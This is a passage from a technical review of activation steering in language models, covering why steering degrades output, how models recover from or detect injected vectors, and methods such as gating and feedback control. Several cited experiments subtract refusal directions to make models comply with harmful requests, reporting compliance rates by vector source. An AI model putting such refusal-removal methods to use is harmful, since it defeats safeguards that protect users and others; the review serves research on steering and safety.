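| Mixing two vectors into a shorter one | Probably less damage | Less damage | Less damage |
| Wider model | No clear prediction | Tolerates longer vectors | Unclear |
| Moving the activation back | Less damage | Less, if this also removes interference | Less damage |

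Random vectors can test this explanation directly. A random vector should move activations at least as far from a low-dimensional surface as a steering vector of equal length does, because a difference between averages of real activations probably points partly along the surface. If damage depended only on distance from the surface, the random vector should do at least as much damage.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the output is far more sensitive to pushes in some directions than in others, so the length of the push can't fully explain the damage. Their finding doesn't settle whether distance from the usual range of activations matters, because equally long pushes may end at different distances from that range, and a large change in the output isn't necessarily damage.

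*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the effects of random and learned vectors on behaviour. In scenarios where Llama 3.1 70B had made something up, Luikham subtracted either a deception direction or a random one at layers 19 to 32, using the same coefficient. Subtracting random directions made 35% of the answers honest on average, compared with 86% and 97% for two deception directions.

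However, the deception and random injections may have differed in total strength. Deception directions at neighbouring layers are probably similar, so 14 injections could add up to nearly 14 times one injection. If Luikham drew a new random direction for each layer, the random injections would add up to only about √14, or 3.7, times one injection.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that, at least for small pushes, 86 to 94% of a random perturbation falls in directions that have no effect on the output, which suggests why a random vector may do little. If that percentage refers to squared length, the part that affects the output has only 24 to 37% of the vector's length. To fit this estimate, the surface account has to count only departures that later layers respond to, which makes it similar to the noise account.

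The difference between adding and subtracting a trait fits the idea of leaving the usual range more naturally than it fits noise. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B in both directions and found that coherence collapsed at lower strengths, and more steeply, when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. Suppressing a trait can move an activation towards the region for neutral text, where ordinary activations are common. Noise can explain the asymmetry only if the activation already contains some of the trait, so that subtraction first cancels it.

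Experiments that mix steering vectors don't distinguish between the two explanations. *Creative Collision* (2026) combined steering vectors for the styles of two film directors. Equal mixtures had a length of about 0.80, compared with 1 for either vector alone, and at high strength they gave lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. *Creative Collision* attributes this to the shorter length. A shorter vector would reduce both interference and the distance that activations move from their usual range.

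*Angular Steering* rotated activations without changing their length and found that the choice of plane matters. It compared a plane containing the activation and the feature direction with one containing the feature direction and the main direction in which the data vary. Rotating in the first plane gave higher and less stable perplexity. The power budget offers a simple explanation, because a rotation in the first plane can replace the entire activation with the feature, while a rotation in the second leaves everything outside that plane unchanged. The surface account can also explain the result, since the second plane follows a direction in which ordinary activations vary.

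However, restoring activations to their usual length isn't enough to prevent damage. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* found that making strongly steered activations slightly longer than usual substantially lowered perplexity, with little change in the steering effect. This counts against the idea that any departure from the usual length is harmful. The added length can't help the next layer directly, because normalisation removes it before that layer reads the activation, so the explanation must involve what later layers add to the residual stream.

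The evidence on width is inconclusive. Larger models stayed coherent at higher strengths when they wrote summaries, as the cross-talk estimate predicts, but their activation vectors may also have been longer, which would make a steering vector of the same size relatively weaker. Comparing sizes within a family such as Gemma 3 doesn't isolate width either, because depth changes too.

### Interference and departure can be the same event

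*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes "hidden pathways", parts of a network that stay inactive on natural inputs in a given context but become active when researchers alter the network's activations. A reader that steering triggers by mistake can be such a pathway. The noise account explains the mistake by too much interference reaching the reader, while the surface account explains it by the activation entering a region where that reader was never active in training.

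Hänni and colleagues proposed a rounding step that illustrates how noise can take an activation outside its usual range. If every feature is either 0 or 1, ordinary activations are combinations of those values. A value of 0.3 on an absent feature is noise, and it also puts the activation outside those combinations. Rounding it to 0 corrects both problems.

But the two accounts aren't equivalent. Suppose legal language and nursery rhymes are two features at right angles, each with a value of 0 or 1, that never occur together in ordinary text. A neuron that computes max(0, legal + rhyme − 1.5) then outputs 0 on all ordinary text. Adding the legal feature to a nursery rhyme makes it output 0.5. The new combination of features causes this change, not interference, because the two directions are at right angles. Conversely, two features whose directions overlap and that often occur together interfere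 even on ordinary text.

Researchers could test the two accounts against each other by steering with vectors of equal length, some for features that overlap with those in the prompt and others for features that rarely occur alongside them. More damage from the overlapping features would favour interference, and more from the rare combinations would favour departure from the surface. None of the experiments above varied overlap and rarity separately.

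## Can a model notice and correct steering while it writes?

A language model generates one token at a time, based on all the text so far. Steering therefore affects later tokens both through the vector added at each step and through the words that earlier steering produced. A small error in those words may grow as the model continues from them, or the model may return to the question while the vector is still being added.

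### How an error carries over to later tokens

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, use a simple equation for this carry-over. Let s be how far the activation at token t has shifted along the steering direction from its unsteered level. In slightly simplified notation,

s at token t + 1 = φ × (s at token t) + g × m + random variation

where m is 1 if token t receives the steering vector and 0 if it doesn't, g is the shift caused by steering one token, and φ is the fraction of the shift that carries over. If every token is steered, the shift settles at g/(1 − φ). That is 2g when φ is 0.5 and 10g when φ is 0.9, so the same α can have very different effects over a long answer. Eshraghi and colleagues assume that φ is below 1, so the shift levels off and fades when steering stops. The equation can't describe a runaway error or a sudden recovery under constant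 steering.

The log-odds equation that Bigelow and colleagues tested allows stronger amplification if we assume each off-topic sentence counts as one more example in the prompt. With α = 1 and the invented values used earlier, 16 such sentences raise the chance of another off-topic sentence from 1.8% to 50%, although the vector never changes.

Steering can also influence later tokens without changing any words, because attention reads stored internal vectors from earlier tokens. *VERS* (2026) measured this influence in 789 answers written by a steered reasoning model. It ran the same text through the model with and without steering, and the stored vectors had very little effect on later tokens. But *VERS* steers only at paragraph breaks, which are 3–5% of tokens, so steering every token could have a larger effect.

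### Recovery in the middle of an answer

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can sometimes recover while steering continues. The researchers gave five models 38 everyday requests, such as how to organise a closet, and steered every token of the answer towards an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while being steered towards a "body positions" feature. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The second attempt explained probability, but included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

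The researchers excluded features that were already active in normal answers to the request and features with abstract labels. For each remaining feature, they searched for the steering strength at which a language-model judge gave first attempts an average score of 30 out of 100. Unsteered answers averaged about 90. The judge counted a new attempt only when the answer contained an explicit restart, such as "wait, that's not right".

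Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. About half of those restarts improved the answer, so the model recovered in 3.8% of all steered answers. The rate was below 1% in each of the four smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 unsteered answers.

Explicit recovery is therefore rare even in the model where it was most common. Silent recoveries may be more frequent, but McKenzie and colleagues couldn't measure them reliably. They tried using a second judge to detect any return to the topic, but a human reader gave the examples it scored highest an average of only 3.3 out of 10.

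The gap between models may not be due to size. McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of scale from the effects of architecture and training. They also steered the models at different depths, the 70B model at layer 33 of 80, which left 47 layers in which it could respond, and the 8B model at layer 19 of 32, which left 13. They chose layer 33 partly because steering there produced clearer self-correction.

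They also tested ten strengths on Llama-3.3-70B and found that recovery peaked slightly below the calibrated strength. This makes sense, because weak steering leaves little to correct and strong steering prevents a coherent correction. But the peak recovery rate was 1.0%, or roughly two of about 226 answers, so the peak's exact position is uncertain.

### What triggers a recovery, and what limits it?

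A model could restart its answer because it detects the injected vector, or because it reads its own off-topic words. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues had an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B continue the openings of steered, off-topic answers. They compared these continuations with steered answers to the same requests.

| | Answers with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
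|---|---|---|
| Off-topic opening, steering off | 7.0–13.5% | about 95% |
| Steering on throughout | 2–3% | about 50% |

The unsteered copy had no injected vector to detect, so reading off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart. Continued steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. Multiplying the two columns gives a successful recovery rate of about 7–13% of answers without steering and 1–1.5% with it.

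After the model restarts, the relevant text it has just written might be enough to keep it on topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 recoveries by scoring the relevance of text written under steering in three conditions.

| Text written under steering | Mean relevance |
|---|---|
| With no on-topic text before it | 8.7 |
| After ordinary on-topic text of matched length | 30.4 |
| After the model's own correction | 54.5 |

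On-topic context accounts for nearly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from especially effective wording in the correction, from other internal mechanisms that correcting engages, or from the model using the steering vector to identify what to suppress.

Selection could also explain part of the gap. The 447 episodes were chosen because the model had recovered, so the highest score comes from successes, while the ordinary on-topic text was not selected for success. Generating several new continuations from just after each correction would give a fairer comparison.

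McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in recovery. They found 26 whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas the rate was 4.2% when they removed random features with similar activity. Each of the first two rates is based on nearly 5,000 answers, so the reduction is unlikely to be due to chance.

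A test on 20 new requests is much less conclusive. Removing the 26 features lowered the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of about three answers. Roughly half of the features were also no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, so they are not a clean detector of off-topic text.

Getting a model to restart is easier than getting the restart to work. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%, so about half of restarts helped with or without the instruction. Training Llama-3.1-8B on written examples of self-correction also made restarts more common but no more successful. A simple explanation under the signal-and-noise account is that the vector interferes with the second attempt just as it did with the first.

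### Are larger models harder to steer?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026) argues that the range of strengths at which steering works may disappear as models improve. If a more capable model recovers from stronger steering, the strength needed to change its answer could exceed the strength at which the model breaks down.

The post includes a small test on Gemma 3 models of different sizes. Its author built a steering vector by subtracting the activation at "hawk" from the activation at "owl" in a sentence about the caracara, which is a falcon. The author then asked the models what type of bird a caracara is and counted how often the answer contained "owl" as the steering strength increased. Five simple Python questions measured the damage to other abilities.

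The smaller models gave the false answer while they could still write code. The larger ones became incoherent before they gave it, so they had no usable range of steering strengths. Two more questions, about Australia's capital and a planet, showed the same trend, but the author tested them only on the three smaller models.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. One mistake in five coding questions changes the score by 20 points, and each vector came from a single pair of words. The author also suspects that false facts are unusually hard to induce, because larger models may store facts redundantly across many layers.

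Commenters on the post raised similar doubts. One suggested that simple vectors push larger models off a more complicated manifold, and that better vectors might not. Another recommended steering more layers and asking more varied questions. That commenter had also tried steering through the model's weights instead, on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and saw no clear decline with size.

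The result can be consistent with the cross-talk estimate, which predicts that wider models tolerate longer vectors before unrelated readers respond, because that estimate concerns only the upper end of the steering window. If a larger model recalls a fact through many components, the lower end rises too, and the window closes if the lower end rises faster than the upper end. Longer activations in larger models can't explain the missing window by themselves, because they would weaken the intended effect and the damage together.

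Training may matter as much as size. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* steered models towards or away from tempting wrong answers. In a Llama model, the rate of such answers ranged from 31% to 69% depending on steering strength. In R1-Distill, a model trained to imitate a reasoning model, the rate varied by only about 5 points, with no steady trend. The same numerical strength may have been too weak for R1-Distill. Written reasoning could also interfere with steering. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Beyond a Single Direction* that the changing internal state it creates may make refusal harder to control.

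### Can a model report an injected vector?

A model can recover by reading the text it has already written, so recovery doesn't show that it has access to the injection. Lindsey (2026) tested for such access in Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey computed vectors for 50 words, such as "dust" and "poetry", told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before writing the word and then named the concept correctly. This excludes answers where the model could have inferred the concept from its own output.

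Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) confirmed the general shift towards "yes" that Hahami and colleagues found.

Detection works best within its own range of injection strengths. Opus 4.1 usually reported nothing when the injection was weak. When the injection was too strong, the concept took over the answer or the text became garbled. Random vectors had to be much longer than concept vectors before the model reported any, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

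The model detected some late injections in a different way. In one answer, it first denied having an injected thought, then wrote "amphitheaters wait, that's odd" and reported one. It may have relied on the word it had just written, much as Llama-3.3-70B can restart after reading its own off-topic text.

A model may also detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers, but its rate of correct identification did not exceed 13.9% at any layer. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time.

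The model could also report an injection that had already stopped. When Lederman and Mahowald steered only the prompt, detection barely changed, but at later layers the answers mentioned the injected concept much less often. Correct names of the concept tended to appear later in the answer than wrong ones. Continued steering therefore seems to help the model name the concept by pushing the word into its answer.

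These reports are not always reliable. At one setting, steering also led Qwen to claim in 29% of answers that it felt as though it had hands. At the layers they focused on, though, Lederman and Mahowald found more reports of injected thoughts than of such false experiences.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found a stronger link between detection and identification in Gemma-3-27B, a model that accepts images as well as text. The model detected and correctly named the injected concept in 34.7% of trials, and gave three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. Asking about injected thoughts produced more correct names than asking for the first word that came to mind, so steering alone does not explain the result.

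### How detection works inside the model

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced Gemma-3-27B's detection of injected vectors to two groups of features. "Gate" features in later layers promote the answer "No" by default. "Evidence carriers" in earlier layers respond to injected vectors and suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "Yes". Restoring the most important gates to their unsteered values cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

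Hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers each contribute a little. This pattern resembles the interference estimate, in which a long vector disturbs many readers slightly. The model may use part of that disturbance as evidence that something is unusual. But some carriers are specific to the injected concept, such as one for geological terms when the concept is granite, so random overlap can't account for all of them.

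This ability seems to depend on training. In OLMo-3.1-32B, reliable detection first appeared after preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The version just before that step reported injections more often when there were none. In Gemma-3-27B, removing the direction associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Training a model to deny having thoughts may therefore hide some of its ability to detect injections.

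### Does detecting steering help a model resist it?

*Steering Awareness* trained seven models to report injected concepts. On concepts absent from training, Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, and the trained model named the concept in 71.2% of cases. None of the trained models gave a false alarm on clean inputs.

The paper models detection as finding a signal in noise. For an ideal detector, the signal-to-noise ratio is

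SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where Σ describes how ordinary activations vary. A push is easier to detect if it is strong or if it points in a direction where ordinary activations vary little. The equation predicts a sharp rise with strength, and in Gemma 2 9B detection went from 0% at α = 0.5 to 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2.

The trained models are not ideal detectors. In a comparison of ways to build steering vectors, the trained Gemma model reliably detected only those that pointed in a similar direction to its training vectors, and it detected none of the random ones. By the formula above, random vectors should be fairly easy to detect, since most directions in activation space show little ordinary variation. One likely reason the model missed them is that its training included random vectors as examples to ignore.

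Models that learned to detect steering did not become better at resisting it. *Steering Awareness* steered five models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions, before and after detection training. All five gave the intended wrong answer more often after training. The rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% for Gemma 2 9B and from 21.2% to 34.8% for Qwen 2.5 32B.

Part of this increase comes from how the test counts success. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent, so they didn't count as the intended wrong answer. The trained model stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The original model therefore seemed more resistant partly because it often failed to answer coherently.

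Detection training also weakened the models in ways unrelated to detection. Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Without any steering, Qwen 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, up from 1% before. The experiment therefore shows that a model can detect steering without resisting it, but not that detection itself makes a model easier to steer. A control model trained for the same time on an unrelated task would help separate the effect of detection from the effects of training in general.

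A model may use different parts to recover from steering and to detect it, since an unsteered copy can restart an off-topic answer even though there is no injection to detect. Researchers could test this by running both kinds of experiment on the same model with the same vectors. If the model recovers no more easily from the injections it reports most reliably, then better detection alone is unlikely to make steering less effective.

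## Which changes to steering reduce the damage, and what do they show about its cause?

Models rarely undo steering by themselves, so most remedies change the steering. Some control the strength of steering or which inputs receive it, and others search for a better direction. Each remedy also tests an idea about what causes the damage, but only if it preserves the intended effect, because weaker steering nearly always does less damage.

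### Setting the angle and the length separately

Adding a steering vector to an activation turns the activation towards the vector's direction and usually makes it longer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* separates these effects. It measures the turn by the cosine between the steered activation and the steering vector, and varies the length independently.

The angle carries nearly all the information about the concept. Linear classifiers recognised concepts such as sentiment and toxicity equally well from original activations and from activations rescaled to length 1, but did little better than chance from the length alone.

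Rotating every activation to the same angle from the steering direction also steers tokens more evenly. Suppose two activations of length 1 have cosines of 0.3 and −0.3 with the steering direction. Adding a steering vector of length 0.5 raises these to 0.64 and 0.21, so one token is steered much more strongly than the other. Rotation can bring both to 0.4.

To test whether length matters, the paper compared rotation at fixed length with a form of vector addition that picks α separately for each token to reach the same cosine. Both methods leave the activation pointing in the same direction, so only its length differs. Compared with vector addition, rotation produced more of the intended effect for small turns but raised perplexity much more for large ones. At a cosine of 0.7, lengthening the rotated activations to 1.2 times their original length gave the lowest perplexity in every test split.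 Vector addition would make an activation 1.4 times its original length if the steering vector starts at right angles to it.

The prompt keeps the same share of the power budget in both versions, so the budget can't explain this difference. The extra length only reduces the weight of later updates. In a model that normalises the stream before every read, making an activation 1.4 times as long has the same effect as dividing every later update to that token by 1.4. Some of the damage must therefore come from what later layers write after reading a steered activation.

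The same reasoning may explain why fixed length works better for small turns. The later layers then have to convert a slight push into behaviour, and their updates carry more weight when the activation is shorter. The paper offers a different interpretation, that length reflects how much information a token can hold.

### Steering only the inputs that need it

A fixed vector pushes on every prompt, including those that don't need steering. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, multiply the push by a gate that depends on the activation. For an added vector, their rule is

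h′ = h + g(h) αv, with g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ·h + b)))

The gate g is a small classifier at each steered layer, with learned constants θ and b. For toxicity reduction, the gate learns to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 ordinary ones. It outputs a value near 1 for activations that resemble those of the toxic sentences and near 0 for the rest.

The table shows how often three models wrote toxic text when steered with a difference-of-means vector. For each method, the researchers chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%.

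| Model | Unsteered | Fixed strength | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

The advantage doesn't depend on that limit. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also compared the methods across a range of strengths, and at equal toxicity the gated version worsened both measures less.

Wikipedia and MMLU contain little toxic text, so the gate should stay mostly closed on them. The result therefore shows that a fixed vector harms unrelated abilities largely because it is applied to text that doesn't need steering. It is not evidence that the vector does less harm when the gate is open.

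In an example with a harmless topic, researchers steered a model away from bananas and gave it the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. With the ungated vector, the model began writing about programming. With the gate, it continued the story, even at twice the strength. But on a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, the gated model drifted into nonsense about numbered files. A toxicity classifier would probably rate such nonsense as harmless, so incoherent answers may account for part of the fall in toxicity.

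A gate can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. If the classifier is uncertain whether a prompt needs steering, g stays near 0.5 and the prompt is steered at about half strength. If it confidently misclassifies a toxic prompt as ordinary, the prompt gets almost no steering. The toxicity tests are encouraging about how gates handle unfamiliar inputs, because the training sentences and the test prompts came from different datasets.

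Training the gates and the steering together left the gates open for every input when there was no penalty for changing ordinary inputs. Training only for the intended effect does not discourage steering on other prompts.

### Correcting the push from layer to layer

Gating is based on the assumption that the vector does too much on the wrong inputs. Later layers also partly undo the vector's push, and a controller addresses that problem. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a standard engineering controller, the kind that keeps machines at a set speed or temperature.

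At each layer k, they calculate the gap r(k) that remains after steering at the earlier layers. This is the average activation on examples of the wanted behaviour minus the average on steered examples of the unwanted behaviour. They then add the vector

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

where K_p, K_i and K_d are constants. The K_p term responds to the current gap, as ordinary difference-of-means steering does. The K_i term keeps growing for as long as a gap persists. The K_d term responds to how quickly the gap is changing, which limits overshoot.

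Suppose the gap starts at 4 and every layer widens it by 1. With K_p = 0.5 alone, the gap shrinks to 2 and stays there, because each correction then only cancels the widening. Adding K_i = 0.1 reduces the gap to 0.05 after six layers, and it then overshoots slightly below zero. Nguyen and colleagues observed the same kinds of behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B and in a 150-layer network with random weights.

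Their fairest comparison uses Angular Steering, which rotates activations without changing their length, so a longer vector can't explain the result. They replaced its difference-of-means directions with the controller's and tried to make five models comply with harmful requests. The success rate rose by 1.6 to 5.8 percentage points, and accuracy on a short mathematics test rose in four of the five models. But they used only about 100 harmful requests, so a gain of two points means the model complied with about two more.

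The toxicity results are less clear. In Llama 3 8B, adding the controller's K_i and K_d terms to the layer-by-layer method lowered toxicity from 1.21% to 0.72%. Perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 9.83 to 9.56, but the perplexity of the model's own text, measured by another model, rose from 5.71 to 6.08. In Gemma 2 2B, toxicity fell and both kinds of perplexity rose, as would happen with stronger steering. The spread between runs was about as large as the differences in toxicity.

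These gains fit the evidence from Hahami and colleagues that later layers remove part of an injected vector. But the gains are small, so removal is probably not the main reason steering fails. The controller also gets no feedback from the prompt, because Nguyen and colleagues compute every u(k) in advance from averages over training examples. An unfamiliar prompt therefore receives the same vectors even if its gap is quite different.

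### Choosing a direction by its measured effects

If interference causes the damage, it should help to choose a vector whose side effects are small. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* does this by predicting what a vector will do. Its authors steered Gemma 2 2B with 50,000 different vectors, measured how each one changed the autoencoder features active in the resulting text, and fitted the equation

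predicted changes = xM + b

Here x is the steering vector, scaled to length 1. The matrix M converts it into changes in 16,384 features, and b contains the changes that tend to occur whichever vector is added. To strengthen feature j, the method steers with

s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

where M_j is column j of M, the direction predicted to raise feature j most for its length. Subtracting the second term counteracts the changes that most steering vectors have in common. It does not cancel the side effects on each feature separately.

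The tests covered nine topics, including weddings, anger and London. A language model rated the text for topic and coherence, and the score was the product of the two ratings, from 0 to 1. At the best strength for each method, the average score was 0.36 for the new method, 0.22 for difference of means and 0.13 for the autoencoder's own feature directions. Part of the gap comes from London, because the older methods almost never produced text about it. Without London, the averages for the new method and difference of means are 0.34 and 0.24. In Gemma 2 9B, the new method's average advantage was smaller, and difference of means scored higher on four topics.

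The pseudoinverse of M, which gives the vector whose predicted changes come closest to strengthening feature j and nothing else, scored only 0.12. It probably fails because trying to cancel side effects exactly magnifies errors in M. Suppose the output responds to one direction with a strength of 1 and to another with a strength of 0.01, and a measurement error makes it seem that the second direction should contribute an effect of 0.05. The pseudoinverse divides 0.05 by 0.01 and gives that direction a weight of 5, compared with 1 for the useful direction. The steering vector then points mostly along a poorly measured direction. Radio receivers that try to cancel interference exactly have the same problem, which engineers call noise enhancement.

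The paper suggests that the simpler rule works, despite ignoring the predicted effects on other features, because M_j already favours directions that do little other damage. The 50,000 vectors were each scaled to raise the model's loss by the same amount, so disruptive vectors received a weaker push and appeared to have smaller effects.

There is less evidence that subtracting the shared changes improves the text. Steering with that term alone raised coherence scores from 0.64 to 0.72, while random vectors did not raise them. But it also put proper nouns into almost every text, and the authors suspect that the judge may have rewarded those. They tested the method with only two short openings, "I think" and "Surprisingly,".

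### Equal lengths, very different damage

The training examples also affect how much damage a vector does. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) built refusal vectors from several safety datasets, scaled them all to the same length and applied them at the same layer. They subtracted each vector while Tülu-3-8B answered 100 harmful requests, to make the model comply. An answer counted as degenerate if it repeated itself or got stuck in a loop, and a degenerate answer could still count as compliant. Without steering, the model complied with 3% of the requests.

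| Source of the vector | Complied, dose 6 | Degenerate, dose 6 | Complied, dose 8 | Degenerate, dose 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 80% | 1% | 88% | 18% |
| WildJailbreak | 75% | 2% | 90% | 50% |
| HH-RLHF | 73% | 1% | 87% | 13% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 48% | 0% | 72% | 3% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 30% | 0% | 38% | 8% |
| Multiple-choice answer letters | 4% | 1% | 0% | 69% |
| Random direction | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

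At dose 8, the share of degenerate answers ranged from 3% to 69% among the learned vectors, partly because some vectors had a stronger effect than others at the same dose. The WildJailbreak vector did much more damage than the PKU-SafeRLHF vector at dose 8, but at dose 6 it achieved about the same compliance as the PKU-SafeRLHF vector did at dose 8, with equally little damage. Some vectors also did more damage than others when their effects were equal. At dose 8, the HH-RLHF and WildJailbreak vectors produced nearly the same compliance, but 13% of answers were degenerate with the HH-RLHF vector and 50% with the WildJailbreak vector.

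The random direction ruined no answers at dose 8 or 10. At dose 12 it ruined 34%, compared with at least 90% for the learned vectors. This is strong evidence that damage doesn't depend only on distance from the surface, because the random direction should then have done at least as much harm as the learned vectors. The result is what we would expect if damage depends on which readers the vector reaches, although the table covers only one random direction and one model.

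The vector from answer letters did the most damage and did not produce compliance. A vector can therefore affect many sensitive readers without affecting the intended one, and such a vector does much more damage than random noise.

Bodin and colleagues' main proposal is to build steering vectors from the model's own fine-tuning data, but their results give little evidence that such vectors work better because the model trained on that data. They scored each vector by the share of prompts it could change at some steering strength without ruining the answer. On Tülu, vectors from the three datasets used in its training scored 0.07 higher on average than vectors from the other four. But the same three datasets had a larger advantage, 0.09, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not known to have trained on any of them. They seem to be better sources for some other reason.

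A failed steering vector for Llama suggests that the refusals and compliant answers used to build a vector need to come from a similar mix of datasets. Bodin and colleagues chose this vector's examples by how familiar they seemed to the model. One dataset supplied 41 of the 128 refusals but only 5 of the 128 compliant answers, so the vector partly represented the difference between datasets. Of the responses it was meant to change, 41% degenerated before they changed cleanly, compared with about 4% for vectors built from randomly chosen examples. Similarly skewed selections did not cause this harm in Tülu, so the mismatch may not be the whole explanation.

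### Reading the signal before the model acts

The vector from answer letters came from different examples than the others, and the researchers took its activations from the answers rather than from the end of the prompt. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of where activations are taken from. They steered three models towards topics, writing styles, refusal and nonsense, and counted an answer as a success only if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable.

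Steering vectors built from activations at the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour had an average success rate of 48%, compared with 20% for vectors built by averaging activations over answers that already displayed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good steering vector represents what the model is about to do, which can differ from what the text already contains.

Activations from just before the behaviour still include a lot of irrelevant content. For example, a prompt designed to make the model mention dogs might end with "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The last activation represents the upcoming mention of a dog, but also the question, the chat format and the unfinished sentence. Ye and colleagues therefore ran the same ending without the instruction and examples about dogs, and subtracted the resulting activation from the original. In Gemma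 2 9B, the activations with and without the dog material were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77.

The table shows success rates for vectors that average the activations, with different things subtracted.

| Model | Nothing subtracted | Examples without the behaviour subtracted | Matching ending subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 29% | 60% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 35% | 55% |
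| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41% | 58% | 73% |

The middle column is the usual difference of means. The improvement from subtracting a matching ending suggests that ordinary steering vectors contain a lot of spurious content. But an output counts as a success only if it shows the behaviour and is readable, so the table doesn't show whether the cleaner vectors steered more strongly or did less damage.

Each figure is also the best result over many layers and strengths, so the absolute rates are too optimistic. When Ye and colleagues chose the layer and strength using separate questions, activations from before the behaviour still gave better vectors than activations from finished answers.

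Another test removed the part of the answer-based vectors that pointed along a direction found just before the behaviour. For vectors averaged over both the prompt and the answer, this cut Gemma's success rate from 52% to 31%. Answers can therefore still supply a useful signal, probably because a model writing in a certain style is also preparing to continue in it.

### Different directions for different inputs

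Even an average with little noise can point the wrong way for some inputs. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps several directions for each attention head it steers. It clusters the head's activations on truthful and untruthful answers separately, then pairs each truthful cluster with an untruthful one so that the directions between paired clusters are as similar as possible. During generation, one version of the method uses the direction for the cluster nearest the current activation. Another uses the direction most closely aligned with the current activation, so that steering changes the activation's direction as little as possible.

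They tested both versions on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and calculated a score by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Across six models, the score rose by an average of 28.5% with the nearest cluster and 34.2% with the closest direction. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which uses one fixed direction per head, raised it by 16.2%.

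In Llama 2 7B, fixed directions increased uninformative answers from 37% to 45%, whereas choosing the closest direction reduced them to 15%. Wang and colleagues attribute ITI's failure to more refusals, but refusals fell from 37% to 31% in their table, so the extra uninformative answers must have been of some other kind. SEA, a method that treats every input the same way, did better than both versions of IDEEA in two of the six models, so directions that depend on the input are not the only way to avoid the problem.

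More freedom in choosing directions made the results worse. When each input could combine any truthful cluster with any untruthful one, the score fell in all six models. It fell again when the number of clusters could vary between heads. Estimation error could explain this, because dividing the examples among more clusters leaves fewer to estimate each direction from.

Wang and colleagues also claim that steering uninformative heads adds noise. They train a classifier on each head's activations to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones, and many of these classifiers do no better than chance. They steer only the heads with the most accurate classifiers, but their main experiments don't compare this with steering the uninformative heads.

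By a rough calculation, steering every head could add almost as much noise as signal. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads. If 32 informative heads each add a vector of length 1 in the same direction, the signal has length 32. If the other 992 heads each add a vector of length 1 in a random direction, the noise has a length of about 31 (√992).

The vectors from uninformative heads aren't truly random. They follow differences between the training examples, such as topic or wording, and other parts of the model may respond to those differences. They may therefore do more harm than random noise of that length. Random noise might do little, since Bodin and colleagues' random vector ruined no answers until it was very long. Steering only the uninformative heads, and comparing the result with the effect of adding random vectors to the same heads, would test the claim.

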